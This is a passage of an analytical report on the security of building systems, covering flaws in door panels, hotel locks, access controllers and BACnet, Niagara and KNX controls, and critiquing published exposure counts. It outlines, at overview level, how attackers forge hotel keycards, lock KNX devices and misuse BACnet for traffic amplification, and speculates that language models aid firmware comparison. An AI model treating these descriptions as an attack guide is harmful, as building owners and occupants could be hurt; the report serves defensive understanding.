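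CISA issued its next warning about the E3 on 24 April 2025, according to GCVE's *ICSA-25-114-04* (2025). CISA's *Nice Linear eMerge E3* (2025) describes a new flaw that lets an attacker run commands remotely on version 1.00-07 and earlier. Judging by the version numbers, 1.00-07 was probably the 2024 upgrade that fixed the 2019 flaws. If so, owners who installed it in March 2024 had to act again about 14 months later.

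The KEV catalogue did little to help E3 owners. According to GCVE's *CVE-2019-7256* (2024), the entry came more than four years after the first attacks, and US agencies were told to contact the vendor for guidance. The catalogue omits another of the 2019 flaws, which can reveal sensitive information, even though attackers are still trying to exploit it. GCVE's *CVE-2019-7254* (2019) lists attempts that Shadowserver's honeypots recorded on 18 October 2026.

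### HID Mercury: one supplier behind many brands

E3 owners knew which company had made their panel, but many other door systems contain a control board from a supplier whose name the owner may never have seen. In 2022 the security company Trellix studied panels from HID Mercury, whose boards more than 20 companies use in their own access control products.

The researchers took control of a panel in their laboratory through connections left on the board from manufacturing, copied its firmware and searched it for flaws exploitable over a network. They found eight, six of which needed no login. By combining two, they gained full control of the panel remotely, unlocked doors and bypassed the monitoring that should have raised an alarm. The product was certified for US government use but contained common, old-fashioned kinds of mistakes.

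Four of the eight flaws were zero-days. HID had already fixed the other four in newer firmware, but nobody had listed them in the public catalogue of flaws. Owners had little reason to install the update quickly, while an attacker could have worked out what had changed by comparing the old and new firmware. If attackers now use language models to make such comparisons, as Google's analysts suspect, fixing a flaw without announcing it protects customers less than it used to.

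A repair for these panels has to pass from HID to the brand, often then to an installer, and finally to the building. HID confirmed that all its partners' products were vulnerable if they used certain boards. CISA's *Carrier LenelS2 HID Mercury access panels* (2022) told customers of one brand, LenelS2, to get the firmware through a partner website and ask a support partner for instructions. Honeywell (2022) published a notice on 2 June. Genetec's *Multiple critical vulnerabilities are affecting HID Mercury™ intelligent controllers* (2022) followed on 16 June, with firmware on Genetec's customer portal.

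The two-week gap between brands was short, but customers of a slower brand could have waited much longer. When Trellix published its findings, it listed one of the eight flaws as still unpatched. In the meantime, LenelS2 customers could switch off the panel's web page, which prevented remote logins to it.

Owners also had to recognise their own equipment in the notices. HID's LP1502 is easy to match because CISA lists it as the S2-LP-1502, but the list also includes the LNL-X2220, whose name has no obvious link to HID. Even the Trellix researchers confused the companies at first. The Record initially linked the flaws to Carrier, which owned LenelS2 at the time, and corrected its story after Carrier objected and Trellix admitted it had misstated several facts.

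CISA knew of no public attack code aimed at these flaws. Neither CISA nor Trellix says how many Mercury panels an outsider could have reached directly from the internet.

### Unsaflok: three million locks that need a visit

Hotel locks, by contrast, are very hard to repair but can't be attacked from another country. *Unsaflok* (Wouters, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes flaws in Saflok locks, made by the Swiss manufacturer dormakaba. Someone with any keycard from a hotel, even an expired one, could forge a pair of cards that opened every room there, including rooms where the guest had turned the deadbolt.

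The locks were on more than three million doors at 13,000 properties in 131 countries. Kaspersky's *Unsaflok* calculates that this is roughly one in six of the world's 17.5 million hotel rooms. The true share is a little lower, because some of the locks are in apartment buildings.

The researchers reported the flaws in September 2022 and met dormakaba at least 13 times. The first hotels received the upgrade in November 2023, 14 months after the report. When the researchers went public in March 2024, hotels and other owners had updated or replaced about 36% of the locks, leaving roughly 1.9 million unfixed. The researchers withheld most technical details to give the remaining owners time to fix their locks.

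Holland explains in *Hacking Hotel Locks; The Saflok Vulnerabilities Expanded* that the locks check cards offline. A hotel therefore can't update them from an office, and a technician has to go to every door to update or replace the lock. The average property has about 230 locks. If each took ten minutes, one technician would need a full working week per property, and all three million locks would take 500,000 hours.

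Schneier on Security's *Security Vulnerability in Saflok’s RFID-Based Keycard Locks* (2024) quotes a WIRED report that the attack exploited weaknesses in both dormakaba's encryption and the underlying card technology. Besides fixing the locks, hotels therefore had to replace the keycards and upgrade the front-desk software and the machines that write the cards. Lifts, car parks and payment systems that accept the same cards sometimes needed changes too.

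It is hard to tell how much of this work remains. If owners had kept up the pace of the first four months, they would have finished in late 2024, but the hotels that started first may have been the best organised. In August 2025 a Michigan Tech student team still drew an audience for an exhibit on hacking the locks, according to Michigan Tech RedTeam's *DEF CON 33*. dormakaba's *Security Support Center* still offers the fix. Guests cannot tell an updated lock from a vulnerable one by looking at it.

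The researchers knew of no real attacks, but some could have gone unnoticed because a lock can record a forged card's use under the wrong card or employee.

### Which flaws work from a distance

A thief needs a card from each hotel they attack and has to take forged cards there in person. Three million vulnerable hotel locks are therefore less useful to an automated attacker than 2,300 door panels on the internet.

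Another dormakaba product, exos 9300, has flaws of both kinds. Large European companies, including energy providers and airport operators, use it to control doors. *Hands-Free Lockpicking* describes more than 20 vulnerabilities that Stockenreitner and Schober found at the security consultancy SEC Consult. It lists what an attacker needs for each of 20 findings, summarized below.

| Main requirement | Findings |
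|---|---|
| Connection to the system's network | 12 |
| Access to the central server | 4 |
| Physical access to the equipment | 3 |
| Copy of the encrypted firmware | 1 |

All four methods of opening doors are among the twelve that need a network connection, and none requires the attacker to touch a lock. One of the four also uses login details that dormakaba built into the software.

SEC Consult found a few dozen vulnerable dormakaba controllers on the public internet, where an attacker could have opened doors directly. They were in clusters, mostly in Spain and the Netherlands. SEC Consult suspects setup mistakes or forgotten test systems, and told dormakaba about them. SecurityWeek quotes dormakaba as saying that exploitation would "only be possible from within the customer's own protected network", which is probably true for most of its several thousand affected customers.

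An intruder can also sometimes reach the protected network from a public area. Companies often add fingerprint readers on the public side of their doors and connect them directly to the internal network. Someone who unscrews such a reader can use its connection to reach the door controllers. Stockenreitner and Schober saw controllers under benches in the check-in area of a large European airport, although dormakaba requires installers to put them in a secured area. They also found that the controllers for a visitor area usually share a network with those for more sensitive rooms, so an intruder can move from one to the other.

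These routes still require a person at each building. An intruder who has taken over a camera PC, as in the GeoVision break-ins, may not need anyone on site if that PC can reach the door controllers over the network, which segmentation would prevent.

An attacker who can open a door over the internet still needs someone there to walk through it, which may explain why the E3's attackers used the panels to flood websites with traffic instead. Stealing employee records or locking everyone out requires nobody at the door, so an attacker could profit from doing either at many buildings at once.

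SEC Consult first contacted dormakaba in April 2024, according to heise online's *Access control systems*. dormakaba's *Security Advisories* dates the public notices to 26 January 2026, about 21 months later. The company said it had closed the flaws gradually through regular releases, which it tested with selected customers, and that it knew of no attacks. Many customers may already have had the fixes before they read about the flaws, but some fixes also require manual changes after the update. The older generation of controllers lacks the hardware to authenticate connections properly, so Stockenreitner and Schober advise owners to replace it.

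The researchers could test exos 9300 only because their company, SEC Consult, had installed it in a new Vienna office in 2017. When the company moved out in 2023, they took the system apart and rebuilt it as a test environment. Outsiders can rarely buy such equipment, and even second-hand parts often need licensed software to run. This has limited how many flaws researchers find, and probably how many attackers find. An AI agent can't take a panel off a wall, but it can search the code without one once someone has copied the software.

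## Building management systems on the public internet: what the scans count

Published totals for building management systems exposed on the internet range from 12,572 to about 180,000, mainly because they include different things. The systems themselves should be easy to count, because many building controllers send their maker, model and firmware version to anyone who connects.

### Why the controllers answer strangers

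The engineers who began work on BACnet in 1987 expected a building's controllers to have their own network, so they did not design for security (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, *The Amplification Threat Posed by Publicly Reachable BACnet Devices*, 2017). In 1999 an extension let BACnet messages travel over the same networks as e-mail and web pages. The standard advice is still to keep the controllers on a separate network, because classic BACnet has no authentication.

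BACnet later gained an optional security layer, but *Active Security Evaluation with Network Scans* (Schricker, 2016) reports that vendors did not implement it. BACnet/SC, the newer encrypted version, is still uncommon.

Schricker's bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich describes an August 2016 scan of 2.8 billion internet addresses that requested the vendor, model, name, location and clock time from each BACnet device. With the vendor and model, Schricker could usually find the product's data sheet and identify the type of controller. The location was much less useful, because in 9,169 of the 13,596 devices with valid answers the field was blank or held what looked like a default entry.

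Some installers enter far more detail. *An Invisible Attack Surface*, a 2026 study by the security company TrendAI, found controllers that exposed room names such as "Server Room 3-East", equipment lists and sometimes contact details for maintenance staff.

Niagara devices also give out information about themselves before anyone logs in, and TrendAI cites an FBI warning about this. Niagara systems do have a login, although TrendAI lists their protocol among those that lack authentication by design. TrendAI's own warning that many of these systems may still have default passwords implies a login. A stranger can therefore identify an exposed Niagara system but needs a password or a flaw to control it.

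With classic BACnet, an attacker may need neither a password nor a software flaw, so an AI agent that finds flaws would add little. It's harder to know which of a controller's many values runs the cooling and what changing one would do. Descriptive names reveal some of this, and a language model could read thousands of them quickly.

An attacker can also misuse a BACnet device without changing any of its settings. Gasser and colleagues found more than 14,000 devices that would send a large reply to a small request. If the request carries a victim's address as its sender, the reply goes to the victim. The median reply was nine times the size of the request, and some devices sent replies up to 120 times the size. Blocking connections from outside would prevent this, but a new password would not.

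### Three scans in twelve days

Rapid7 and the scanning company Censys also scanned for BACnet in the first half of August 2016. Schricker filtered the results of all three scans to find the valid answers.

| Date | Scan | All responses | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Rapid7 | 19,397 | 414 |
| 10 August | Schricker | 17,765 | 13,596 |
| 12 August | Censys | 16,997 | 10,998 |

The number of exposed devices can't have risen from 414 to 13,596 in nine days. Rapid7 received 8,991 identical error messages, and Schricker suspects that Rapid7's request did not follow the BACnet standard. A device that returns a BACnet error is presumably still a BACnet device, so 414 is the number of useful answers and a very poor measure of how many devices were exposed.

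The two better scans also found BACnet devices at partly different addresses. Schricker's scan got responses from 1,598 addresses that did not respond to Censys, and Censys got responses from 809 that did not respond to Schricker. Some devices had probably changed address in the two days between the scans. Others may have reacted differently to the two requests, or their owners may have blocked one of the scanners.

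Four months later, the same Munich group found 16,485 valid answers, 21% more than in August. Nearly all of the increase came from checking more ports, because this time Gasser and colleagues scanned all sixteen of BACnet's standard ports. The main port produced 84.4% of the valid answers, or about 13,900, which is close to the August figure.

The group repeated this scan three times in 2017. In July it received 758,611 responses, nineteen times as many as in February, while the number of valid answers fell slightly, from 16,645 to 16,351. Most of the extra responses were exact copies of the researchers' own requests, which misconfigured routers may have sent back, so the increase did not show that more buildings were exposed.

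### Which counts can be compared

The counts below come from different years and methods.

| Date | Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Schricker | BACnet devices, main port | 13,596 |
| December 2016 | Gasser and colleagues | BACnet answers, sixteen ports | 16,485 |
| 2017 or later | Censys | BACnet servers | 16,899 |
| Winter 2021–22 | DIVD, from Shodan | BACnet systems in an index | 29,736 |
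| January 2022 | DIVD, own scan | BACnet systems | 12,572 |
| 2025, monthly | Umbelino | Addresses using any of 15 protocols | about 180,000 |
| March 2026 | Censys | Niagara systems | 40,200 |

The third row comes from Censys' *17K Building Control (BACnet) Servers Connected to the Internet*. The page has no date, but the newest flaw it discusses has a 2017 catalogue number.

DIVD, a Dutch institute whose volunteers look for vulnerable systems and warn the owners, gives two counts in *Exposed BACnet Devices*. The larger, 29,736 devices, came from Shodan, the commercial index behind several of the camera counts. DIVD then ran its own scan and found 12,572. DIVD does not explain the gap, but Shodan may have listed some devices under several addresses, as probably happened with the cameras, or included honeypots and devices that had since gone offline.

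DIVD calls all 12,572 systems vulnerable, but its case record, *Exposed BACnet devices* (2022), names no specific flaw and covers any version of BACnet. The institute was evidently counting exposed devices and treating the protocol's lack of authentication as the vulnerability. That is reasonable, since the devices accept commands from anyone who can reach them, but the count doesn't measure how many owners had installed their updates.

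Schricker's count and DIVD's own scan are the fairest to compare, since both were made by contacting the devices directly. They suggest a fall of about 8% in five and a half years. That could easily be due to a difference in method, given how much the results of the three August 2016 scans differed.

Umbelino's 2025 count of 180,000 covers fifteen protocols, including those for electricity substations and fuel tanks. Modbus and Niagara together account for about half of it, and Modbus connects sensors and machinery in every kind of industry. The count is therefore not comparable with the 13,596 from 2016, and the difference between them is not evidence of a thirteenfold rise.

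Even one company's totals can mislead when they count different things. Censys' *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide* (2024) counts services, while the company's 2026 report counts about 134,000 hosts, the machines that offer them. Censys puts the 2024 figure at about 129,000 hosts, so by its own measure exposure rose by about 4%. Comparing the 2026 host count with the 2024 service count would instead suggest a fall of 8%. SecurityWeek pointed out that Shodan showed roughly 110,000 systems when the 145,000 figure came out.

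### What a protocol scan leaves out

A building management system may have a web page for its operators as well as a connection for its controllers, and a scan for BACnet finds only the controller connection. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* reports about 1,500 exposed systems in the United Kingdom found through eighteen automation protocols, and roughly 1,700 exposed web pages for administering such equipment. More than 80% of those pages, or at least 1,360, were for building controls.

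BACnet counts are also heavily skewed towards North America. Of the devices Gasser and colleagues found, 60% were in the United States and 20% in Canada. KNX, another building-control standard, is popular in Europe, so a European country may have a low BACnet count just because its buildings use something else.

Specialised equipment may need its own search. Forescout, a security company, counted 12,976 exposed refrigeration control services in 99 countries (Ahmed, 2026, *12,976 Refrigeration Controls Found Exposed Online in 99 Countries*). An attacker who changed the refrigeration temperatures could spoil food or medicines. Adding these services to the BACnet total would double-count any that also use BACnet.

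Adding the BACnet and Niagara totals would count some devices twice, because about 13% of the BACnet devices in Schricker's scan were Niagara stations. The current number of exposed building systems is probably in the tens of thousands. That is far below the three million cameras and recorders, but one controller may run the heating for a whole building.

### Is exposure falling?

In 2025 Bitsight's *180,000 ICS/OT Devices and Counting* warned that the number of exposed industrial devices might reach 200,000 in less than a year, but it did not. For the thirteen protocols that Bitsight had also tracked in 2024, Umbelino found that the number peaked in January 2025 and then stayed at about 170,000 a month for the rest of the year. He also found a slow rise in the other services these controllers offer, such as web pages and file transfer, so a controller that used to have one way in may now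 have several.

The best series of counts for building systems alone covers Niagara, and it is hard to interpret. Censys' *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) gives 43,167 systems in June 2025 and 40,200 in March 2026, a fall of 6.9%. But the count climbed above 62,000 in September, and Censys does not know why. The trend therefore depends on the dates compared, with a rise of about 44% from June to September and a fall of about 35% from September to March. It seems unlikely that owners connected 19,000 systems and then removed them all within months. A change in the scanning, or a large batch of decoys, would explain the spike at least as well.

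Warnings have had little effect on the totals. In March 2017 the response team of Germany's research network passed the Munich group's findings to 76 other response teams and to a coordination centre for the United States and Canada. The number of valid answers fell 2.4%, from 16,645 in February to 16,247 in August. An earlier campaign about industrial devices had led to fixes for about 8% of them.

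Part of the trouble was that the addresses kept changing. Over the four Munich scans, 10,841 addresses responded at least once but not every time. By the time a warning reached the right network, the device might have moved to another address. In October 2026, Geller reported in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow* that neither disclosures of flaws nor hacking campaigns had much reduced the amount of important infrastructure left online.

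Most of these devices probably don't need to be on the public internet. Shadowserver's *Accessible ICS Report* says it is "extremely unlikely" that such equipment needs to respond to queries from the internet in any form. Owners may well need remote access, but they can have it without letting anyone on the internet connect.

### From 73,847 records to 6,300

TrendAI tried to count exposed industrial and building controls near American data centres by searching Shodan for devices within a kilometre of 1,063 sites. It took the sites' coordinates from a Business Insider investigation and did not contact the devices itself.

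The search returned 73,847 records. Removing duplicates and obvious errors left 14,510 combinations of a device and a port. TrendAI scored how convincingly each resembled real equipment and kept 6,300, less than a tenth of the original number.

The discarded records included badly configured web servers, test systems and honeypots. TrendAI identified 17 likely honeypots because each used more than five industrial protocols at one address, which real controllers rarely do. Other records appeared only because unrelated software used the same port. On the port used by one utility protocol, about 90% of the results were false positives.

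The filter can also remove real devices. A controller that gives a short or unusual answer looks much like a false match, so the 6,300 may exclude some real devices and include a few decoys.

TrendAI calls the 6,300 "devices", but they came from 3,991 internet addresses. Only 143 of those addresses responded in more than one industrial protocol, too few to explain the difference, so many must have responded in the same protocol on several ports. Each of these could be several controllers behind one router, or one controller counted more than once. The number of machines could therefore be anywhere between about 4,000 and 6,300.

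Most of what TrendAI found was building control equipment, with relatively little factory or power equipment. BACnet accounted for 3,664 of the 6,300 and Niagara for 1,453, together 81%. This breakdown is the study's most solid result because it depends on how the equipment responded, not where it was.

The share that counts as vulnerable depends on the definition. TrendAI says 83.7% are inherently vulnerable because of the protocols they use, but it matched only 15.3% to a published flaw with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The second figure is more useful to an owner who wants to know what an update would fix, though TrendAI relied on reported versions and did not test any device.

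All 237 controllers made by Delta Controls still appeared to have a 2019 flaw that lets an outsider run code on them, more than six years after the fix was released. Another 548 devices belonged to three product lines that no longer receive fixes.

Earlier estimates of the vulnerable share depended just as much on what the researchers chose to count. Forescout's *How Secure Is Your Building Automation System* cites a 2019 count of 22,902 reachable devices, of which 9,103, or about 40%, had flaws that Forescout had discovered. But the count included only models that Forescout's researchers had studied, so the 40% does not apply to building systems in general. In an undated BACnet study, Censys identified more than 2,000 systems that one serious flaw could affect, but said it could not tell which of them had the patch.

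### Do the devices belong to data centres?

TrendAI's headline places thousands of exposed control systems "near data centers". Its own explanation of how it located them makes that claim very weak.

An internet address doesn't contain a device's location. Location databases estimate it largely from where an internet provider registered a block of addresses, which is often a regional office or the middle of a city. In TrendAI's example, a controller in a Manhattan office and another in a Bronx warehouse might both appear at City Hall.

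This happened to nearly all the data. The 6,300 devices were mapped to 82 points, and 15 points close to city centres held 92% of them. One point held 925. A search within a kilometre of a data centre therefore found the data centres near one of these points, along with every controller the database had placed there.

Such databases are much better at identifying the country. Schricker compared devices' clocks with the time zones of the countries where a database had placed them. In the ten countries with the most devices, between 88% and 99% of the usable clocks matched. But a matching clock can't show whether a controller is in a data centre or a nearby dentist's office.

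TrendAI's study shows that cities with data centres have many exposed building controls, but TrendAI acknowledges that it cannot tie the devices to particular buildings. It wrongly says that this limitation "strengthens our core finding". The same cities also have many offices, hotels and hospitals, and a search around any of these would probably have found the same devices.

TrendAI also notes that most of the devices used ordinary business internet lines. It suggests that facilities staff had connected a data centre's cooling through a separate line, outside the firewalls that protect the servers. That may happen, but devices in an office block with no connection to a data centre would look the same in a scan.

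The best evidence for the headline is that 16 of the 6,300 devices (0.25%) are from Vertiv and Liebert, brands that specialise in cooling and backup power for data centres. Some of these probably do belong to data centres, although a hospital or bank with its own server room might buy the same equipment.

### Are newer data centres more exposed?

TrendAI found exposed devices near 13.1% of the data centres first permitted in 2021 or later, and near 4.9% of those first permitted before 2010. The last column gives the average number of exposed devices per site across all sites in each group, calculated from TrendAI's averages.

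| First permit | Sites | Sites with devices nearby | Share | Devices per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 266 | 13 | 4.9% | 4.2 |
| 2010–2015 | 203 | 17 | 8.4% | 4.6 |
| 2016–2020 | 267 | 27 | 10.1% | 3.3 |
| 2021 onwards | 327 | 43 | 13.1% | 6.5 |

The headline obscures the fact that only 100 of the 1,063 data centres had any exposed devices nearby. The last column also lacks the steady rise with each period. The newest sites still have the highest figure in that column, but it is about 1.5 times the figure for the oldest, compared with 2.7 times for the share of sites.

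The sites are not independent observations. If they were, a gap as large as 13 in 266 against 43 in 327 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But if ten new data centres stand within a kilometre of the same city-centre point, all ten count as exposed because of the same controllers. With 92% of the devices on fifteen points, the whole comparison may depend on a few neighbourhoods.

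The percentages therefore mostly measure how often a data centre stands close to a point where a database places addresses. That could differ between old and new sites for reasons unrelated to security, such as where land was available. The errors in location aren't random, and nobody can tell from the published figures whether they widen or narrow the gap that TrendAI reports. Random errors would normally narrow a real gap, in which case the true one might be larger than reported.

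TrendAI reasonably suggests that new sites might be more exposed because builders are in a hurry and modern controls come ready for remote access. Testing this would mean asking data-centre operators which addresses their building controls use, or running the same search around similar places without data centres. Until someone does that, the 13.1% and 4.9% are not evidence that the AI building boom has made data centres more exposed.

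### What Claroty's percentages mean

Claroty studied building systems from inside the organisations that own them, which avoids the problem of unknown owners. In its survey of 529 organisations, *State of CPS Security 2025* (2025; CPS stands for "cyber-physical systems"), 75% had building management devices with known exploited vulnerabilities. Claroty reports that 69% had devices with flaws that ransomware groups had used, and 51% had devices that both contained such flaws and were insecurely connected to the internet.

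News reports presented these shares of organisations as shares of devices. Mitchell (2025), in *Three-quarters of building systems exposed to cyber risks*, wrote that 51% of the systems were insecurely connected. That would be about 238,000 of the survey's 467,000 devices, more than the 180,000 addresses that Bitsight saw each month worldwide across fifteen protocols. Both figures could be right, because a scan may not find every insecure connection, but the comparison was reason to check the 51% figure before publishing it.

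The average organisation in the survey had about 880 devices, so it was much more likely than a small one to have at least one with an exploited flaw.

Claroty's published share of devices is far lower. In a press release, Claroty (2025) said that 2% of the devices in the worst-affected organisations had both ransomware-linked flaws and an insecure connection. That would be about 9,300 devices even if those organisations owned every device in the survey.

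The company's blog gives the 51% as a share of all the organisations, which makes about 270, but its press release gives it as a share of those that already had exploited flaws, which would make about 200. The blog's version is more likely, since it lists the 51% alongside the 75% and 69% as findings about organisations in general.

The 529 organisations are ones that Claroty observes, not a random sample. If they have hired a security company to watch their equipment, they may be more careful than average. They are also large, so the percentages are a poor guide to the risk for a landlord with one building and a dozen controllers.

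## Building controls that were locked, disabled or misused

In October 2021 a German engineering firm asked the Austrian security company Limes Security for help with an office building it could no longer control. An intruder had wiped and password-locked about three-quarters of the building's several hundred control devices, which used the European KNX standard, according to Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021).

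### The KNX lockouts

A KNX system has no central controller. Each light switch, shutter motor and ventilation unit stores its own settings, so the firm had to restore hundreds of devices. It still had a copy of the programming but could not load it. KNX lets an installer set a key on each device, and nobody can then reprogram or reset the device without that key. The intruder was able to set the keys in this building because nobody had done so before.

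*House of Br1cks*, a set of slides by Eberstaller, one of the Limes investigators, lists lights, heating, ventilation and shutters among the things that stopped working. A dentist in the building could not work because the drills ran on compressed air that the system controlled. For several weeks, staff switched the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers.

The manufacturers considered the devices beyond repair and recommended replacing them, which would have cost more than $100,000. The KNX Association, which maintains the standard, tells owners who lose a key to return the devices to the manufacturer, but Limes found that most manufacturers can't recover a key. The firm sent Limes four locked devices from different makers. Limes recovered the key from one that lacked a memory protection others had. The intruder had used the same key everywhere, so the firm had the building running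 again within 30 minutes of entering the key. If that device had also had the protection, the owner would probably have had to replace the devices.

Nobody knows who did it, and the system kept no logs. Limes thinks the intruder came in through a gateway exposed to the internet. In December a second European firm reported a very similar lockout. It suspected that the intruder had used a gateway that builders had installed for construction and forgotten to remove.

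Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022) reports that attackers had hit at least 20 buildings by November 2022, and that the attacks had slowed but not stopped. The attackers had not asked for a ransom, and Ampere News suggests the motive was vandalism or practice for something bigger.

CISA (2026) added the weakness to its KEV catalogue on 15 July 2026, four years and nine months after the German firm's call. inside.lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) took this as confirmation that the attacks "never stopped". CISA's notice cites evidence of active exploitation but gives no dates or frequency. By then, someone had published working attack code. SecurityWeek's *Building Automation System Exploit Brings KNX Security Back in Spotlight* reported that this prompted the manufacturer Schneider Electric to warn its customers.

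There is no patch, because the weakness is part of the standard. CISA passes on the KNX Association's advice that installers should always set the key themselves and give it to the building's owner. This costs almost nothing, but an owner who later loses the record of the key will be locked out much as the German firm was.

ABB's *Setting or activating the BCU key by a "Cyber Attack"* (2022) told customers they could avoid such attacks "very easily" by never connecting a KNX system directly to the internet. ABB sells KNX equipment, and its advice puts the responsibility on the installer. Eberstaller agrees that the solution is obvious to IT staff but points out that electricians set up these systems. The advice does not seem to have reduced exposure much. *KNX standard for domestic and commercial building automation vulnerability* (Keuper, 2019) found 17,444 exposed KNX sites before the lockouts,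 and recent scans still find more than 16,000.

This kind of lockout may be uncommon outside KNX. Eberstaller's team looked at similar devices from other systems, and most had some sort of factory reset.

### A heating failure that nobody intended

In late October 2016 the heating controllers in two apartment buildings in Lappeenranta, Finland, began restarting every few minutes. The building manager, Valtia, noticed strange alarms and couldn't reach the system remotely, according to OODA Loop's *Internet Attack shuts off the Heat in Finland* (2016). Heating, ventilation and hot water failed for a time. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reported that the trouble lasted until 3 November, in freezing weather, and that limiting the network traffic fixed it.

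Both reports described an attack on the heating system. The Finnish communications regulator, Viestintävirasto, concluded instead in its annual security review, *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), that the attackers were using the controllers to flood a target outside Finland, much as Mirai's operators used cameras, and that the controllers could not cope with the extra traffic. Either account would explain why limiting the traffic helped, but the regulator collects incident reports from across the country and was better placed to tell where the attack was aimed. Dark Reading was still describing the case as an attack on heating systems five years later.

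Whether attackers intend to cut off heating matters for predicting such attacks, because those who do have to find out which controller heats which building. The criminals in Lappeenranta only needed a device that could send traffic, and they probably never knew what it was for.

Viestintävirasto's review also cites a May 2016 news report that criminals broke into the unprotected remote management of cooling systems at Finnish ice rinks and used it to send text messages to paid services. They presumably collected part of the charge, so, like the botnet operators, they could make money without changing the temperature.

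### Supermarket freezers in 2026

The most recent attacks affect refrigeration. Jones and Geller (2026), in *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*, reported on 3 November that US military investigators were working with French agencies after hacks also hit domestic bases. Three days later, Arghire (2026), in *US Agencies Urge Organizations to Harden Refrigeration Controllers*, reported that blood banks in Europe had also been targeted.

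These attacks look more deliberate than the Finnish ones, because attackers have hit the same kind of equipment at several kinds of site. But that would also fit a botnet that happened to infect one popular controller model. In that case, any spoiled food or blood would be a side effect, as the cold apartments were in Finland.

Attackers also soon targeted two of the 14 flaws that VulnCheck disclosed in Copeland's XWEB EVO refrigeration controllers, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Hackers Probe Newly Disclosed Flaws in Copeland Refrigeration Controllers*. In his headline, Kovacs describes hackers probing the flaws, which is a weaker claim than saying they took over any controllers. His article appeared on 16 November, at least two weeks into the European attacks, so the probing may be unrelated to them.

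### Google's Sydney office

In 2013 two researchers from the security company Cylance, Billy Rios and Terry McCorkle, got into the Niagara system that ran Google's Wharf 7 building in Sydney. They were scanning the internet for industrial equipment, not looking for Google, when they noticed the device, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers hack Google's Australian office building*.

Researchers broke into the building management system at Google Australia's Wharf 7 office through flaws in its Niagara software. Niagara's maker, Tridium, had fixed the flaws the year before, but nobody had installed the update, according to iTnews' *Researchers gain root to Google Australia's office system*. The researchers obtained the system's most powerful password. Threatpost reported that the device they accessed was connected to the heating and cooling and to an alarm panel. They looked at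 building plans, diagrams of the water pipes and alarms, but changed nothing, according to Softpedia's *Unpatched Building Management System Exposes Google's Wharf 7 HQ to Hackers*. McCorkle, one of the researchers, said they could have installed hidden malware.

Nobody was harmed in this case, so unlike the KNX lockouts, it shows what an intruder could have done rather than what intruders chose to do. It also shows that a company with good security engineers can leave its building system unpatched. At Google, the reason was probably that the system was someone else's job, as it is in most offices, rather than a lack of expertise.

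### The Niagara flaws of 2025

Rios and McCorkle criticised Tridium in 2012 for responding slowly to the flaws they reported. When the security company Nozomi Networks reported new flaws more than a decade later, it said that Tridium "worked swiftly". *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Tridium Niagara Framework* does not give the date when Nozomi told Tridium about the flaws, so outsiders can't check how quickly Tridium responded.

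Nozomi found 13 flaws in Niagara, which became ten entries in the public catalogue of flaws. An intruder could combine two of them to take complete control of a Niagara device, but only if the intruder can already intercept traffic on the building's network and the owner has set the device to send its logs without encryption. Niagara's security dashboard shows a warning about that setting.

Nozomi rates eight of the ten flaws as requiring the attacker to have an account on the system, and it scores none above 7.7 out of 10. The Hikvision and Dahua flaws of 2021 needed no login, so they were far better suited to automated attacks over the internet.

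Nozomi scores one of the flaws, CVE-2025-3941, at 5.4 and says it requires an account, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-22468* (2025) gives it the maximum score of 10, on an older scale, and treats it as needing no login. Nozomi discovered the flaw and Tridium confirmed it, so the lower score is more credible. An owner who prioritized updates by the higher score would fix this flaw before much more dangerous ones.

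The dates that are public run as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Positive Technologies publishes its entry on CVE-2025-3941 |
| 4 June 2025 | Latest update to that entry, which names fixed versions 4.10.11, 4.14.2 and 4.15.1 |
| July 2025 | Trade press covers Nozomi's findings |

The July coverage, which includes The Hacker News' *Critical Flaws in Niagara Framework* (2025), therefore appeared at least about a month after the fixed versions were on record. Nozomi had found the flaws in version 4.13, which appears to have no separate fix, so owners running it had to move to a newer version, a bigger job than installing a small update. Version 4.15 was easy to overlook because Nozomi's list of affected versions omits it, though Tridium's *Update Your Niagara Software to Address Several Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists it.

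Many manufacturers sell Niagara under their own brand names, so a fix has to pass through the brand and a contractor, as with HID Mercury's door panels. The clearest evidence of this is another controls company's reprint of Tridium's bulletin on its own product updates page. The reprint informed customers about the fix, but it isn't evidence that anyone installed it in their buildings.

Attackers do not seem to have used the ten flaws. Radical Notion's *Tridium Niagara Framework Vulnerabilities*, an automatically compiled page, lists no known exploitation of any of them and no public attack code. This is unsurprising given the conditions for exploiting them, especially since an intruder on the same network can often control BACnet devices without exploiting any flaw.

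### Why these attacks are rarer than attacks on cameras

In 2021, Dark Reading named only two precedents for the German lockout that had made headlines: Lappeenranta and a 2016 ransomware attack that affected the room locks of an Austrian hotel. Meanwhile, attackers were hijacking hundreds of thousands of cameras.

Much of the gap comes from the number of targets. About three million cameras and recorders are exposed, compared with tens of thousands of building systems. The CameraSwarm operator took over 14,530 devices, more than 700 times as many as the 20 buildings in the KNX lockouts. That is roughly one in 200 exposed cameras and recorders and one in 800 exposed KNX systems, so the rates differ only about fourfold. This comparison understates how often cameras are taken over, because CameraSwarm was a single five-week campaign among many. But it suggests that a large part of the difference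 in headlines is unrelated to how well buildings are protected.

Lower profit probably explains much of the rest. The KNX attack needs no new software flaw, and the official record of the weakness, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-4346*, rates it as automatable. Attackers could therefore have locked thousands of buildings. As far as anyone knows, they locked a few dozen at most and asked for nothing, which a shortage of skill can't explain. Stephen Cobb, an independent risk researcher, told Dark Reading in 2021 that criminals still found enough victims through phishing and badly protected remote logins.

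Criminals could make money by locking a building's controls. The German owner faced a bill of more than $100,000 and had a building full of tenants without heating, so a demand for $30,000 might well have succeeded. Cobb thought the attack had everything needed for ransomware. Criminals may have ignored this kind of extortion out of habit, in which case one well-publicised payment could change their minds.

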